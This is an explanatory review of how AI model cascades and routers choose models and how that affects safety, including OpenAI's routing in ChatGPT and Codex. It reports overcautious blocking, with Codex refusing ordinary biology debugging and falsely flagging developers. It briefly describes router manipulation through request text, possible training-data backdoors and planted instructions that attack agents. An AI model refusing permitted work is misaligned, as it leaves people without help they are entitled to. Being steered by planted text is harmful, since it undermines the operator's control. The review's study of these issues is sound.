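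API-TAIL instead measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model. Different settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift, then counts the replies that still look out of place. On 26 endpoints that the company judged to be serving the advertised model, false alarms stayed below 7%. When 10% of replies were substituted, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. With the hosts' default settings, it caught an older Qwen model 69% of the time when one provider served it and never when the developer's own platform did.

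Even a perfect version of this test would reveal little about quantization, because API-TAIL counts 8-bit weights as legitimate and includes precision changes among its normal settings. That is reasonable if the concern is fraud, but a safety auditor would want to know about some of the differences the test is designed to ignore.

*Forty Questions* (2026) describes a cheaper audit that uses one-word answers. The researchers put 96 questions, four times each, to 104 endpoints available through OpenRouter, for $7.20 in total. They compared each endpoint's answers with profiles of 94 models and with same-day answers from other hosts of the same model. The second comparison doesn't require running the model, but it can't detect a change that most of the hosts have made.

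These statistical tests can also miss changes that affect only certain kinds of requests, a weakness that matters more for safety than for billing. API-TAIL's simulations choose the substituted requests at random, while routers and fallbacks choose them by content. Gao and colleagues tested endpoints with snippets of Wikipedia, and API-TAIL used ordinary conversations, code and mathematics. A host could easily pass such tests while sending only risky requests to a weaker model, or after adding or removing a safety filter.

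For closed models such as Claude or GPT, outsiders have no weights to compare with. They can collect replies from the same endpoint on two dates and test whether the endpoint has changed. Some providers also return the probabilities of the tokens a model chose. Cai and colleagues consider these the strongest evidence available from software, but using them also requires a trusted copy of the model.

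The most direct proof would come from a *trusted execution environment*, secure hardware that can certify which program and weights it is running. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced throughput by less than 3%. But the host has to install it and let customers check the certificate. Until hosts do this, an auditor interested in safety can at least run the test by Gao and colleagues, which works with any prompts, on harmful requests that the original model is known to refuse.

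## Cascades and routers: how they choose a model and how safe the result is

Many operators switch between models to save money, and they do so openly, unlike a host that cheats its customers by secretly swapping in a cheaper model. In March 2023, a million tokens of input cost $30 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and $0.20 with GPT-J, a small open model. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) estimates that a small business would pay about $21,000 a month for a GPT-4 chatbot if 15,000 customers each asked it six questions a week.

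Many of those questions are presumably as simple as the one about the jacket, and a much cheaper model could answer them, but the operator doesn't know which ones. A cascade tests this by running the cheaper model on the question, while a router predicts it from the question alone. Researchers built both to save money without losing quality, so most studies measure cost and quality. Only a few have examined what happens to harmful requests.

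### How a cascade decides to stop

Chen and colleagues tried their cascade on a set of 10,000 headlines from financial news. For each one, a model had to decide which way the headline implied the gold price was moving. The cascade worked like this:

1. GPT-J reads the headline and answers.
2. A scorer, a far smaller model called DistilBERT, reads the headline and the answer and rates the answer's reliability from 0 to 1.
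3. If the score is above 0.96, the cascade returns GPT-J's answer and stops.
4. Otherwise J1-L, a cheap model from the company AI21, gets the same headline. The cascade accepts its answer if the score is above 0.37.
5. If that fails too, GPT-4 answers, and the cascade returns its answer without scoring it.

The second threshold is much lower, probably because rejecting GPT-J's answer costs only a call to another cheap model, while rejecting J1-L's costs a call to GPT-4. Nobody set these numbers by hand. An optimiser chose the models, their order and the thresholds from labelled examples, so as to

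maximise E[quality of the returned answer], subject to E[c_1 + … + c_z] ≤ b

E is the average over questions, z is the step at which the cascade stops, c_i is the cost of the i-th call, and b is the average budget per question. The sum includes every call up to z because the operator also pays for answers that the cascade throws away.

The cascade was 1.5% more accurate than GPT-4 alone, with a budget of one-fifth of GPT-4's cost. It could beat GPT-4 because the models make different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model such as GPT-J was right.

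The discarded answers limit the savings. With two models, the average cost is c_small + p × c_large, where p is the share of questions that the cascade passes to the large model. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, the cascade saves money only while p is below 90%. People whose questions it passes on also have to wait for both models. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that small models often fail on complex tasks, and each failure triggers a full run of the large model. A cascade therefore suits a shop's chatbot better than a service for hard mathematics.

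The models in this example are long obsolete, but later cascades kept the design and mostly changed the test for stopping. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) gives the general form, in which each model has a rule that returns 0 to answer and 1 to pass the question on. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025), several small models answer, and the system keeps one of their answers if they agree closely enough in meaning. In their March 2026 survey of the field, Moslem and Kelleher describe a cascade for programming tasks in which each model writes tests for its own code, and the code has to pass enough of them. Just asking a model how confident it is works badly, since in experiments they cite, models' reported confidence had little to do with whether they were right.

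These rules test whether an answer is good, not whether the model should have given it. If the small model complies with a harmful request, its answer is fluent and relevant and may score well. If it refuses, a scorer trained to recognise correct answers may count the refusal as a failure, and the cascade then passes the request to a stronger model, which may comply.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the small model complies with 100 and refuses 900. The scorer accepts 90 of the harmful answers but only half of the refusals, so 460 requests go on to the large model, which complies with 2% of them, or about nine. The cascade therefore produces 99 harmful replies, almost as many as the small model would alone, even though the much safer large model answers nearly half of the requests. Passing on 460 requests at random would have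 produced about 63. An operator who estimated the harm only from how often each model answers would therefore underestimate it.

### How a router predicts which model will do

A router can't score an answer, because no model has written one yet. The best-known early design, by Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, chooses between one strong, expensive model and one weak, cheap one. It estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would win a comparison and applies a threshold α:

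use the strong model if P(strong wins | x) ≥ α, otherwise the weak one

Here x is the request. Raising α saves money because more requests go to the weak model.

The estimate comes mainly from Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 of these votes. On average, each pair of models appeared in fewer than 0.1% of them, so the researchers grouped the models into ten tiers by score. They treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They trained the router only on each question and which side had won, without the answers. They also added about 1,500 multiple-choice questions with known answers, and some 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, at a total cost of around $700.

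One version of the router borrows a technique from film recommendations, called matrix factorisation. It represents each model and each question as a list of numbers, combines the two lists into a score δ(M, x) for how well model M would answer x, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(strong wins | x) = σ(δ(strong, x) − δ(weak, x))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.73 if the strong model's score is 1 higher, and 0.88 if it is 2 higher. With α at 0.8, the router would send the question to the strong model only in the last of these three cases.

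To measure success, Ong and colleagues calculate how much of the quality gap between the two models the router recovers:

gap recovered = (router − weak) / (strong − weak)

If the weak model averages 6 out of 10, the strong one 9 and the router 8, the router has recovered two-thirds of the gap. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the matrix factorisation router recovered half the gap between Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and GPT-4 by sending 13.4% of questions to GPT-4. A router choosing at random would have had to send 49%.

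Routers with a larger pool usually estimate the quality Q_i(x) and cost C_i(x) of an answer from each model i, then choose the model with the highest value of

Q_i(x) − μ × C_i(x)

where the operator sets μ according to how much money matters. Moslem and Kelleher object that a single blended score treats all mistakes as interchangeable. Sending an easy question to an expensive model wastes a little money. A wrong or dangerous answer from a cheap model can do a good deal more damage, but if the quality estimate doesn't reflect that damage, neither will the choice of model.

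### How much routing gains

Moslem and Kelleher conclude that a well-designed router can outperform even the best single model. It is harder to say how often this happens. Every method in their comparison tables beats at least one alternative in its own paper, but the papers use different metrics, pools of models and ways of counting cost.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, ran ten routing methods on common data. In their test with flagship models of 2025, the best single model was GPT-5. The top routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost, but several did worse than simply sending everything to GPT-5. The commercial router run by OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate. It chose from its own pool of models, though, which Li and colleagues couldn't change. (OpenAI's routing of ChatGPT and Codex requests is a separate case.)

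The same study suggests that routers learn less about individual questions than their designs imply. In a test with 20 small models, the leading routers did about as well as a simple rule that used the best model for each dataset. They may have learned little more than how to tell mathematics from programming. On the 410 questions that at most three of the models could answer, two of the leading routers chose a model that answered correctly less than a quarter of the time.

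Researchers seldom test routers on requests unlike those in the routers' training data, and Moslem and Kelleher call this a real gap. Routers also become outdated when a provider updates a model in the pool. If a router learned that one model answers medical questions carefully, it would keep sending them to that model even after an update made its answers careless.

*MultiTurnRoute* (2026) finds that existing routers route each request without using the conversation before it. Such a router would treat "And how much of the second one?" as harmless, whatever the user had been discussing. Some newer routers also use queue lengths and each model's recent response times, so the model a person gets can depend on how busy the service is. Abbas and colleagues warned that load might change a system's behaviour, and these routers are designed so that it does.

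A router's choice can also be manipulated. According to Moslem and Kelleher, Shafran and colleagues showed in *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) that text in a request can steer a router towards a particular model.

### Where harmful requests go

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested which model routers send harmful requests to. They gave 50 prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to three of the routers from *RouteLLM*, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral-7B as the weak one. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, which choose between a larger and a smaller model from the same developer. For comparison, the last column gives results for single-operation arithmetic, which a weak model can handle.

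| Router | Harmful prompts sent to the strong model | Simple sums sent to the strong model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix factorisation | 4% | 100% |
| BERT (a small text classifier) | 8% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 100% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 69% | 70% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% | 64% |

Mistral-7B complied with every harmful prompt. GPT-4o refused them all when they were sent as plain requests, though one kind of jailbreak succeeded 60% of the time. A system using the matrix factorisation router would therefore comply with about 96% of the plain requests, compared with 50% if it chose between the models at random. GPT-4o alone would comply with none, so testing only GPT-4o would have told researchers almost nothing about the safety of this system.

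The routers sent nearly all the simple sums to GPT-4o, even though these were easy. This is evidence against the idea that they classed the harmful prompts as easy, and the study doesn't show that they did. Kassem and colleagues think the routers rely on the category of a request instead of its difficulty, and that this probably comes from the training data. Of the 48 harmful prompts that went to Mistral-7B, 45 closely resembled examples in that data. The researchers call this a possible backdoor, but they present no evidence that anyone planted the examples. Their explanation is also somewhat inconsistent, because they write in the discussion that the training data related to AdvBench mostly favoured the strong model, which should have made the routers more likely to choose that model.

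The votes may be part of the problem. Someone who asks Chatbot Arena for something dangerous may well vote for whichever model provides it. A router trained on such votes would correctly predict that the more cautious model loses, and would send the request to the other one. Kassem and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be worth checking before training a router on people's preferences.

The models are old (Mistral-7B came out in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024), and a current small model might refuse most of these prompts, so the 96% figure is not an estimate for today's services. For the Amazon results, the study doesn't report how often the smaller Claude model complied with the 90% of harmful prompts it received. If it refused them as reliably as the larger one would have, the routing did no harm.

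A more recent study, *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), shows that a weaker model is not necessarily less safe. It compared 12 open-weight models on nearly 39,000 queries, about half of which tested safety. The study defines safety broadly, to include privacy, stereotypes and fairness as well as harmful requests and attempts to hijack the model. Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model from Cisco, ranked first for safety and ninth for usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth for safety and fourth for usefulness. A router that always chose the more capable of these two would make the service less safe.

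The researchers also varied how many tokens each model could write. For a coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, usefulness rose from 10% to 79% as the limit grew to about 4,000 tokens, but safety peaked at 120. A safe answer to a harmful request is often a short refusal, so the extra tokens bought no extra safety. (The scoring complicates this a little. A reply with no final answer counted as zero even on the safety queries, though an empty reply to a harmful request hurts nobody.)

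Their own router, SCRouter, keeps the two qualities apart. It estimates usefulness U_i(x) and safety S_i(x) separately, and a small classifier estimates the probability w(x) that the request is a safety matter. The quality that goes into the routing decision is then

Q_i(x) = (1 − w(x)) × U_i(x) + w(x) × S_i(x)

The value of w should be close to 0 for a question about the jacket, so that the router picks a useful model, and close to 1 for a request about poisons, so that it picks a safe one.

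The table compares SCRouter with four other routers on queries from sources used in their training and from new sources. A score of 0 means the router did no better than random choice at the same cost, and 100 means it always made the best possible choice.

| Router | Ordinary queries, familiar sources | Safety queries, familiar sources | Ordinary queries, new sources | Safety queries, new sources |
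| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCRouter (largest version) | 52.9 | 72.0 | 49.6 | 47.3 |
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| RADAR (linear) | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| CARROT-KNN | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| NIRT | 32.8 | 17.1 | 26.9 | −14.3 |

The worrying results are in the last column, for safety queries from new sources, where R2-Router and CARROT-KNN were hardly better than chance and NIRT was worse. All of them remained moderately good on ordinary queries, so an operator who monitored only the usefulness of the answers would have seen some decline but no sign that safety had collapsed.

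SCRouter held up much better, but its performance also dropped. Its classifier recognised 99.6% of the safety queries from familiar sources but only 74.2% of those from new sources, so it treated about a quarter of the latter as ordinary questions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe SCRouter as a way to control costs and "not a safety guarantee".

### One router, two baselines

All these scores compare a router with random choice and with perfect choice. They don't compare it with the operator's simplest alternative, which is to pick the safest model and send it every request. Bhatti and Vaddina make that comparison in *False Floors* and find that the result depends on how one picks the safest model.

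Bhatti and Vaddina used published results from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests, in which 44 models had each responded to the same 393 harmful requests. The requests (listed as "behaviours" in HELM's data) fall into seven categories, including copyright. Two AI judges had marked the replies, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted a reply as harmful if either judge flagged it. Because every model had responded to every request, they could calculate, without running the models again, what any router would have delivered.

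Their router reads the request and predicts the chance that each model will respond harmfully. It then chooses the model with the lowest score, where

score_i(x) = λ × p_i(x) + (1 − λ) × p̄_i

Here p_i(x) is the predicted chance for this request and p̄_i is model i's average over all requests. The router chooses a model separately for each request when λ is 1 and always uses the same model when λ is 0. The researchers set λ using the training data.

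To simulate a change in what people ask, they divided the requests into five groups, keeping each category within a single group. They trained the router on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been used for testing. Each test therefore covered only categories that were absent from the router's training data.

They compared it with two fixed choices. The *deployable baseline* is the model that did the least harm on the training groups, which an operator could identify before launch. The *hindsight baseline* is the model that did the least harm on the test group. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful reply. Each of the first three rows is an average over 200 pools of models.

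| Models in the pool | Hindsight baseline | Router | Deployable baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

In the row with two models, the router would let through 223 harmful replies per 1,000 harmful requests. The hindsight baseline would let through 187, which makes the router look worse than no router by 36 replies. The deployable baseline would let through 230, which makes the same router, with the same replies, look better by seven.

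An operator can't achieve the 187, because that would require knowing in advance which model will do best on future requests. The hindsight baseline is also called a fixed model, but the researchers choose it anew for each test group, which makes it a perfect router between categories. Suppose model A responds harmfully to 10% of copyright requests and 30% of an equal number of other requests, while model B does the reverse. Either model alone averages 20%, but the hindsight baseline uses A for copyright and B for the rest, and gets 10%.

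As the bottom row shows, in each test group at least one of the 44 models did no harm, so the hindsight baseline scores zero and no router can beat it. But even the safest single model did harm on 3.3% of the 393 requests.

Bhatti and Vaddina aim this criticism partly at Li and colleagues, whose benchmark also picks its best single model in hindsight. But Li and colleagues choose once for the whole test, which gives that model less of an advantage. When Bhatti and Vaddina chose that way on HELM, in a companion analysis of the same data, the advantage of hindsight shrank from 4.5–11.3 percentage points to 2.2–8.4. On the benchmark's own results with all 20 small models, the advantage disappeared because the same model was best with or without hindsight. The criticism therefore doesn't overturn Li and colleagues' finding that many routers fail to beat a single model.

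### How little the router was routing

The router in this test beat the deployable baseline, but it split the requests in a test group between models in only 0.5% of two-model pools and in none of the larger pools. Tuning had pushed λ to zero or close to it, and the router had in effect become another method for picking one model. It usually picked the same model as the deployable baseline, and the median difference between them was exactly zero.

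A second run shows where the average gain comes from. The router's harm differs from the baseline's by

share of requests sent to another model × (harm of that model − harm of the baseline), both measured on those requests

In that run, the router never departed from the baseline in 91.5% of 750 cases with two models. The overall gain of 1.55 percentage points came entirely from the other 8.5%, where it must have averaged about 18 points. This large gain came from the router picking a better model for the whole test group, and a more careful way of choosing one model might achieve the same.

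The router stopped judging requests individually because it couldn't predict harm accurately enough. A common measure of this accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that a harmful case gets a higher risk score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The predictions reached 0.65 on unfamiliar categories, but with two models, a router that judged every request individually would have needed about 0.79 to match the deployable baseline.

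Routing for safety does work as long as people keep asking for the kinds of things the router has seen before. Bhatti and Vaddina also split the 393 requests at random, so that every category appeared in both the training and test sets. The AUROC rose to 0.86, and the router beat even the hindsight baseline, by 2.4 points with two models. Hindsight itself added only 0.3 points there.

Bhatti and Vaddina give more weight to the shifted test because a safety router is meant to handle requests that its training didn't cover. That seems right for new forms of misuse, but the test is harsh for everyday traffic, since an operator is unlikely to train a router without any copyright requests. Most deployments probably fall between the two tests, and an operator can find out where by keeping the newest month of requests out of training and testing on those instead of a random sample.

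The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Removing the 100 copyright requests from the set of 393 cuts the extra advantage that hindsight gains from unfamiliar categories from 4.1 points to 1.1. With 44 models, the advantage of hindsight is 11.3 points when either judge can flag a reply, but 1.2 points when only the GPT judge can. Only three of seven collections of safety tests passed the statistical test that the researchers had fixed in advance. In three of the four that failed, the researchers observed no harm from some models, which left little room for an effect.

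None of these harm rates account for refusals of harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models refused such requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A router that minimises harm will tend to favour models like this, and so will an operator who picks a single model by its harm rate. Tests of routed systems should therefore report this refusal rate alongside the harm rate.

### When the danger arrives after the choice

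A router has to choose a model for an AI agent before the agent starts its task, using only the user's request. Even if that request is innocent, the agent may later read a web page or an email in which an attacker has planted instructions.

Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that on AgentDojo, a collection of such tests, a router that always chose the best model before the task began would reduce harm by at most one or two percentage points compared with the best fixed model. The gain is small largely because one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already resisted nearly every attack. The researchers accept that this doesn't establish what would happen in a pool of models with different weaknesses, and they found no suitable data on that.

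Cascades also gave small gains. The researchers examined 96 cascades, and 16 did less harm than the alternatives available at the same planned budget, by at most 0.47 points. Six of those 16 cost more than planned. Thirteen of the 16 were also as useful as the alternatives. In 12 of these, the reduction in harm came from the cheap model rather than from passing on hard cases, so the operator could have used the cheap model alone. In the thirteenth, passing cases on cut harm by 5.7 points.

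A system can instead switch models mid-task, when something looks wrong. Bhatti and Vaddina simulated a system that hands the task to a fallback unless the first model points out the planted instructions. Because some models almost never point them out, the system handed over 94% to 98% of tasks, and was essentially as safe as the fallback.

They then simulated an attack that made one of the models less likely to notice the instructions. When the system had a fallback that resisted nearly all the attacks, harm fell by 4.9 to 10.6 points, because the attack caused more handovers to a safer model. Without that fallback, the same attack increased harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. An operator who tracked only how often the first model noticed an attack would have seen that rate fall in both cases.

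## OpenAI's routing of ChatGPT and Codex requests

Bhatti and Vaddina could only simulate a router's results, but OpenAI deployed a router in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and made it the default for all signed-in users. GPT-5 included several models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model that answered most questions, a slower *reasoning model* (which works through a problem at length before replying), and a router that chose between them.

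The router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the task needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it after release on signals that included when users switched models, which replies they preferred, and how often answers were correct. OpenAI doesn't list safety among these signals. Like routers trained on Chatbot Arena votes, this one could have learned to avoid the more cautious model. Outsiders can't easily check this. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the router's architecture or training data.

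Once users reached their usage limit, a mini version of each model handled their further requests, so someone on the free plan could get replies from four models in one afternoon without choosing any of them. Paying users could select the reasoning model themselves. OpenAI announced all this at launch, but the announcement doesn't mention any label showing which model wrote a reply.

### Separate scores for each model

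OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports safety results for each model separately. The table, calculated from the card's scores, shows how often jailbreak prompts produced an unsafe reply.

| Subject of the jailbreak prompt | Reasoning model | Fast model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% |

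An appendix covers the mini models, so every model that the router could choose had its own safety evaluation. But the safety results don't include how often the router sent prompts like those in the evaluations to each model. For non-violent crime, ChatGPT's failure rate could have been between 0.5% and 6.6%, or outside that range, because the router took the content of each request into account.

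OpenAI tested parts of the finished product. Some of its red-teamers worked inside ChatGPT, and two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways to attack it through *connectors*, which link ChatGPT to services such as email. The two groups reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. These tests may well have used the router, but the red-teaming focused on the reasoning model, and the published results don't isolate the router's effect.

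The router's choice also affected which safeguards applied. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and monitored it in two steps. A quick classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second reasoning model then judged whether the reply was safe to show. OpenAI ran this system on all traffic to the reasoning model and its mini version, and doesn't mention the fast model. Leaving the fast model unmonitored is defensible if it couldn't help much with a weapon, but it means the router could determine whether a biology question was monitored.

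Falling back to a mini model did not always reduce safety. On difficult biology prompts written by expert red-teamers, the mini reasoning model replied safely 93.6% of the time and the full one 92.1%. On a hard set of health questions, the full reasoning model scored 46.2%, its mini version 40.3% and the fast model 25.5%. For hard medical questions, the router's choice between the fast and reasoning models therefore mattered more than whether the user had run out of quota.

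Even when a request reached the model that OpenAI had benchmarked, the published scores could overstate the performance that users got. OpenAI ran its launch benchmarks at high reasoning effort, which it describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. After release, it also adjusts how long models think. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a change on 10 January 2026 accidentally reduced the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. Between those dates, users who chose that setting got a shorter thinking time under the same model name.

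Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after GPT-5 launched that its router had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Presumably the fast model was answering questions that needed the reasoning model. Neither model had changed, so repeating the tests in the system card wouldn't have revealed the fault.

For GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI continued to route each query through a setting called Auto and to report safety scores separately for the fast and reasoning models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that developers couldn't use Auto through the API. Outside researchers therefore had to measure the routed product through ChatGPT itself. Willison also complained that OpenAI gave very little detail about what its main safety benchmark tested.

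### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI designed the GPT-5 router so that users would not have to pick a model, but in September 2025 it began using routing to override their choice. It had announced on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that a reasoning model would answer when its system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

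People who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, noticed the change and objected, mainly, it seems, because OpenAI was swapping the model without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" in a reply that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. He said that OpenAI was testing a safety router that worked message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

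Naming the model only when a user asks is a weak form of disclosure, because the user has to suspect a switch first. The router also handles the question as a separate message, so the reply might name the model now active instead of the one that wrote the puzzling message. A small label with the model's name would hardly upset a user in crisis, although a banner announcing that software has detected the crisis could. That risk is a case for discretion, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument in its announcement.

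It's also hard to say which evaluation applied to the replies people received that month. Turley wrote that the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a "GPT-5 designed to handle these contexts", but he didn't name a version. GPT-5's reasoning model had a system card, but OpenAI hadn't yet introduced its tests for mental health and emotional reliance.

On 3 October, OpenAI began routing sensitive messages from Auto and other non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model, instead of the reasoning model. GPT-5 Instant answered more quickly, and OpenAI reported that after retraining it handled sensitive conversations as well as the reasoning model did. Users still had to ask to find out which model was answering.

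OpenAI published the test results later, on 27 October, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). They show how often replies to deliberately difficult conversations complied with OpenAI's rules.

| Subject | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
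| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The improvement is large, even considering that OpenAI built the first two tests around cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI ran those tests on the August model only in retrospect, so ChatGPT's default model had been in use for weeks before anyone had the 27.3% figure. The addendum doesn't include the reasoning model, so readers can't verify that the new fast model had caught up with it.

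A better comparison for the people who objected is between GPT-4o, which they had requested, and the new GPT-5 that OpenAI was serving instead. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists compared the two on difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 on severe mental health symptoms, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide. Two clinicians rating the same reply agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so the percentages are imprecise, but they support OpenAI's claim that the switch gave people in distress a safer model.

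They don't test the router, which also had to recognise distress. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and warns that catching most cases of something so rare will produce false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of all others. Out of a million messages, it would flag 450 correctly and about 5,000 wrongly, so more than nine out of ten switches would affect people who had shown no such signs. OpenAI may reasonably accept that, because a needless switch does much less harm than a missed crisis. But so many false alarms do strengthen the users' case for a visible notice.

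OpenAI estimates from live traffic that replies about self-harm and suicide that fell short of its standards became 65% less common as it rolled out the improved model and "additional safeguards". This is the closest thing to a test of the whole stack, but it doesn't separate the effect of routing from that of retraining, so the router may have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

OpenAI retired both GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its release notes up to the end of May, it didn't announce an end to the sensitive-conversation routing or name a new destination for it. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI included the new mental health and emotional reliance tests in its standard checks.

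### Suspected cyberattacks in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes, edits and runs software for its users. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI gave it a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). OpenAI restricted the riskiest uses and withheld full API access (Goldman, *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, 2026).

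Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or from somebody planning to break into it. OpenAI set up automated monitors for suspicious activity and a way for security professionals to verify their identity. It warned that the monitors might affect legitimate developers while it adjusted them, but didn't explain in the announcement that one effect would be a different model answering their requests.

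*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that when a classifier flagged a conversation, OpenAI's system sent the entire request to GPT-5.2, which was less capable of cyberattacks. After repeated flags, the system could send all of that account's requests to GPT-5.2, including harmless ones, until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired.

This safeguard differs from the one for people in distress, where OpenAI chose a served model that it expected to behave better. GPT-5.2 only had to be worse at hacking than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it could reduce the danger even if it refused no more often. Refusal scores are therefore a poor measure of whether the rerouting worked, and a better one is how much each model could actually help an attacker. The rerouting also deprives wrongly flagged developers of the improvement they wanted from GPT-5.3-Codex.

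One such developer discovered the switch on 12 February. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, a subscriber to the expensive Pro plan wrote that they had been using Codex since the morning, and that in the afternoon it suddenly became much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on Codex's detailed logs and found a completed response from "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". They said they were already verified. A bug had apparently been flagging some people by mistake, and OpenAI seems to have fixed it soon afterwards.

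Anyone who knew where to look could find the served model's name in the log, but Codex users don't normally read raw logs while they work, and this one did so only after a hunch. GPT-5.2 had its own safety evaluation, which OpenAI published when it released the model in December 2025, but separate evaluations of the two models don't reveal much about a job that one starts and the other finishes. A developer who doesn't know about the handover may also trust the second half of the work more than they should.

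OpenAI then promised to add notices throughout Codex that would tell people about the rerouting and link to the verification page. A user quotes this plan in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The user doesn't name the source, but the wording is clearly a company statement. The same user accused OpenAI of using "false triggers" to take the model away from people who already had it. By the end of April, Vaughan reported that the notice had arrived. Complaints about false alarms continued, and he counted dozens on Codex's public issue tracker.

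For requests through the API, OpenAI planned to return an error with the code "cyber_policy" instead of substituting another model. An error is more disruptive because it may stop a program, but users can tell that GPT-5.3-Codex did not answer.

### What OpenAI does now

With GPT-5.6, in mid-2026, OpenAI at first let users decide whether to switch models. The three models, from largest to smallest, were Sol, Terra and Luna. When a request looked risky, Codex displayed a notice and ran an additional check, which could take some time. The user could wait or retry with Luna. In the June version of its help article, OpenAI promised that Codex would not "silently switch models through this control". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers all three models, so Luna also had its own safety assessment.

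By July the article, now titled *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer included the offer of a faster model. After the check, the user got either the requested model's answer or no answer. This ended hidden substitution, but it meant that a wrongly flagged request got no answer, when a weaker model's answer might have been better than nothing. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a researcher reported that even debugging code or summarising papers often produced the message "This content can't be shown".

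OpenAI launched the GPT-6 family in September 2026. In late November, it still listed rerouting to a fallback model among the possible responses to a risky cyber request, along with blocking or slowing the request. Depending on the product, the user may now see a message that the request was rerouted. OpenAI's help page doesn't name the fallback, so users can't tell which model's safety evaluation to look up. If the fallback is GPT-6 Sol or Luna, its evaluation is in an appendix that OpenAI added to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 22 September.

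The API still returns an error. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its specialised cyber models, a customer can also lose access to a model after enough suspicious activity, apparently for seven days. If the customer's application doesn't give each user a separate identifier, one person's activity may cause the whole organisation to lose access.

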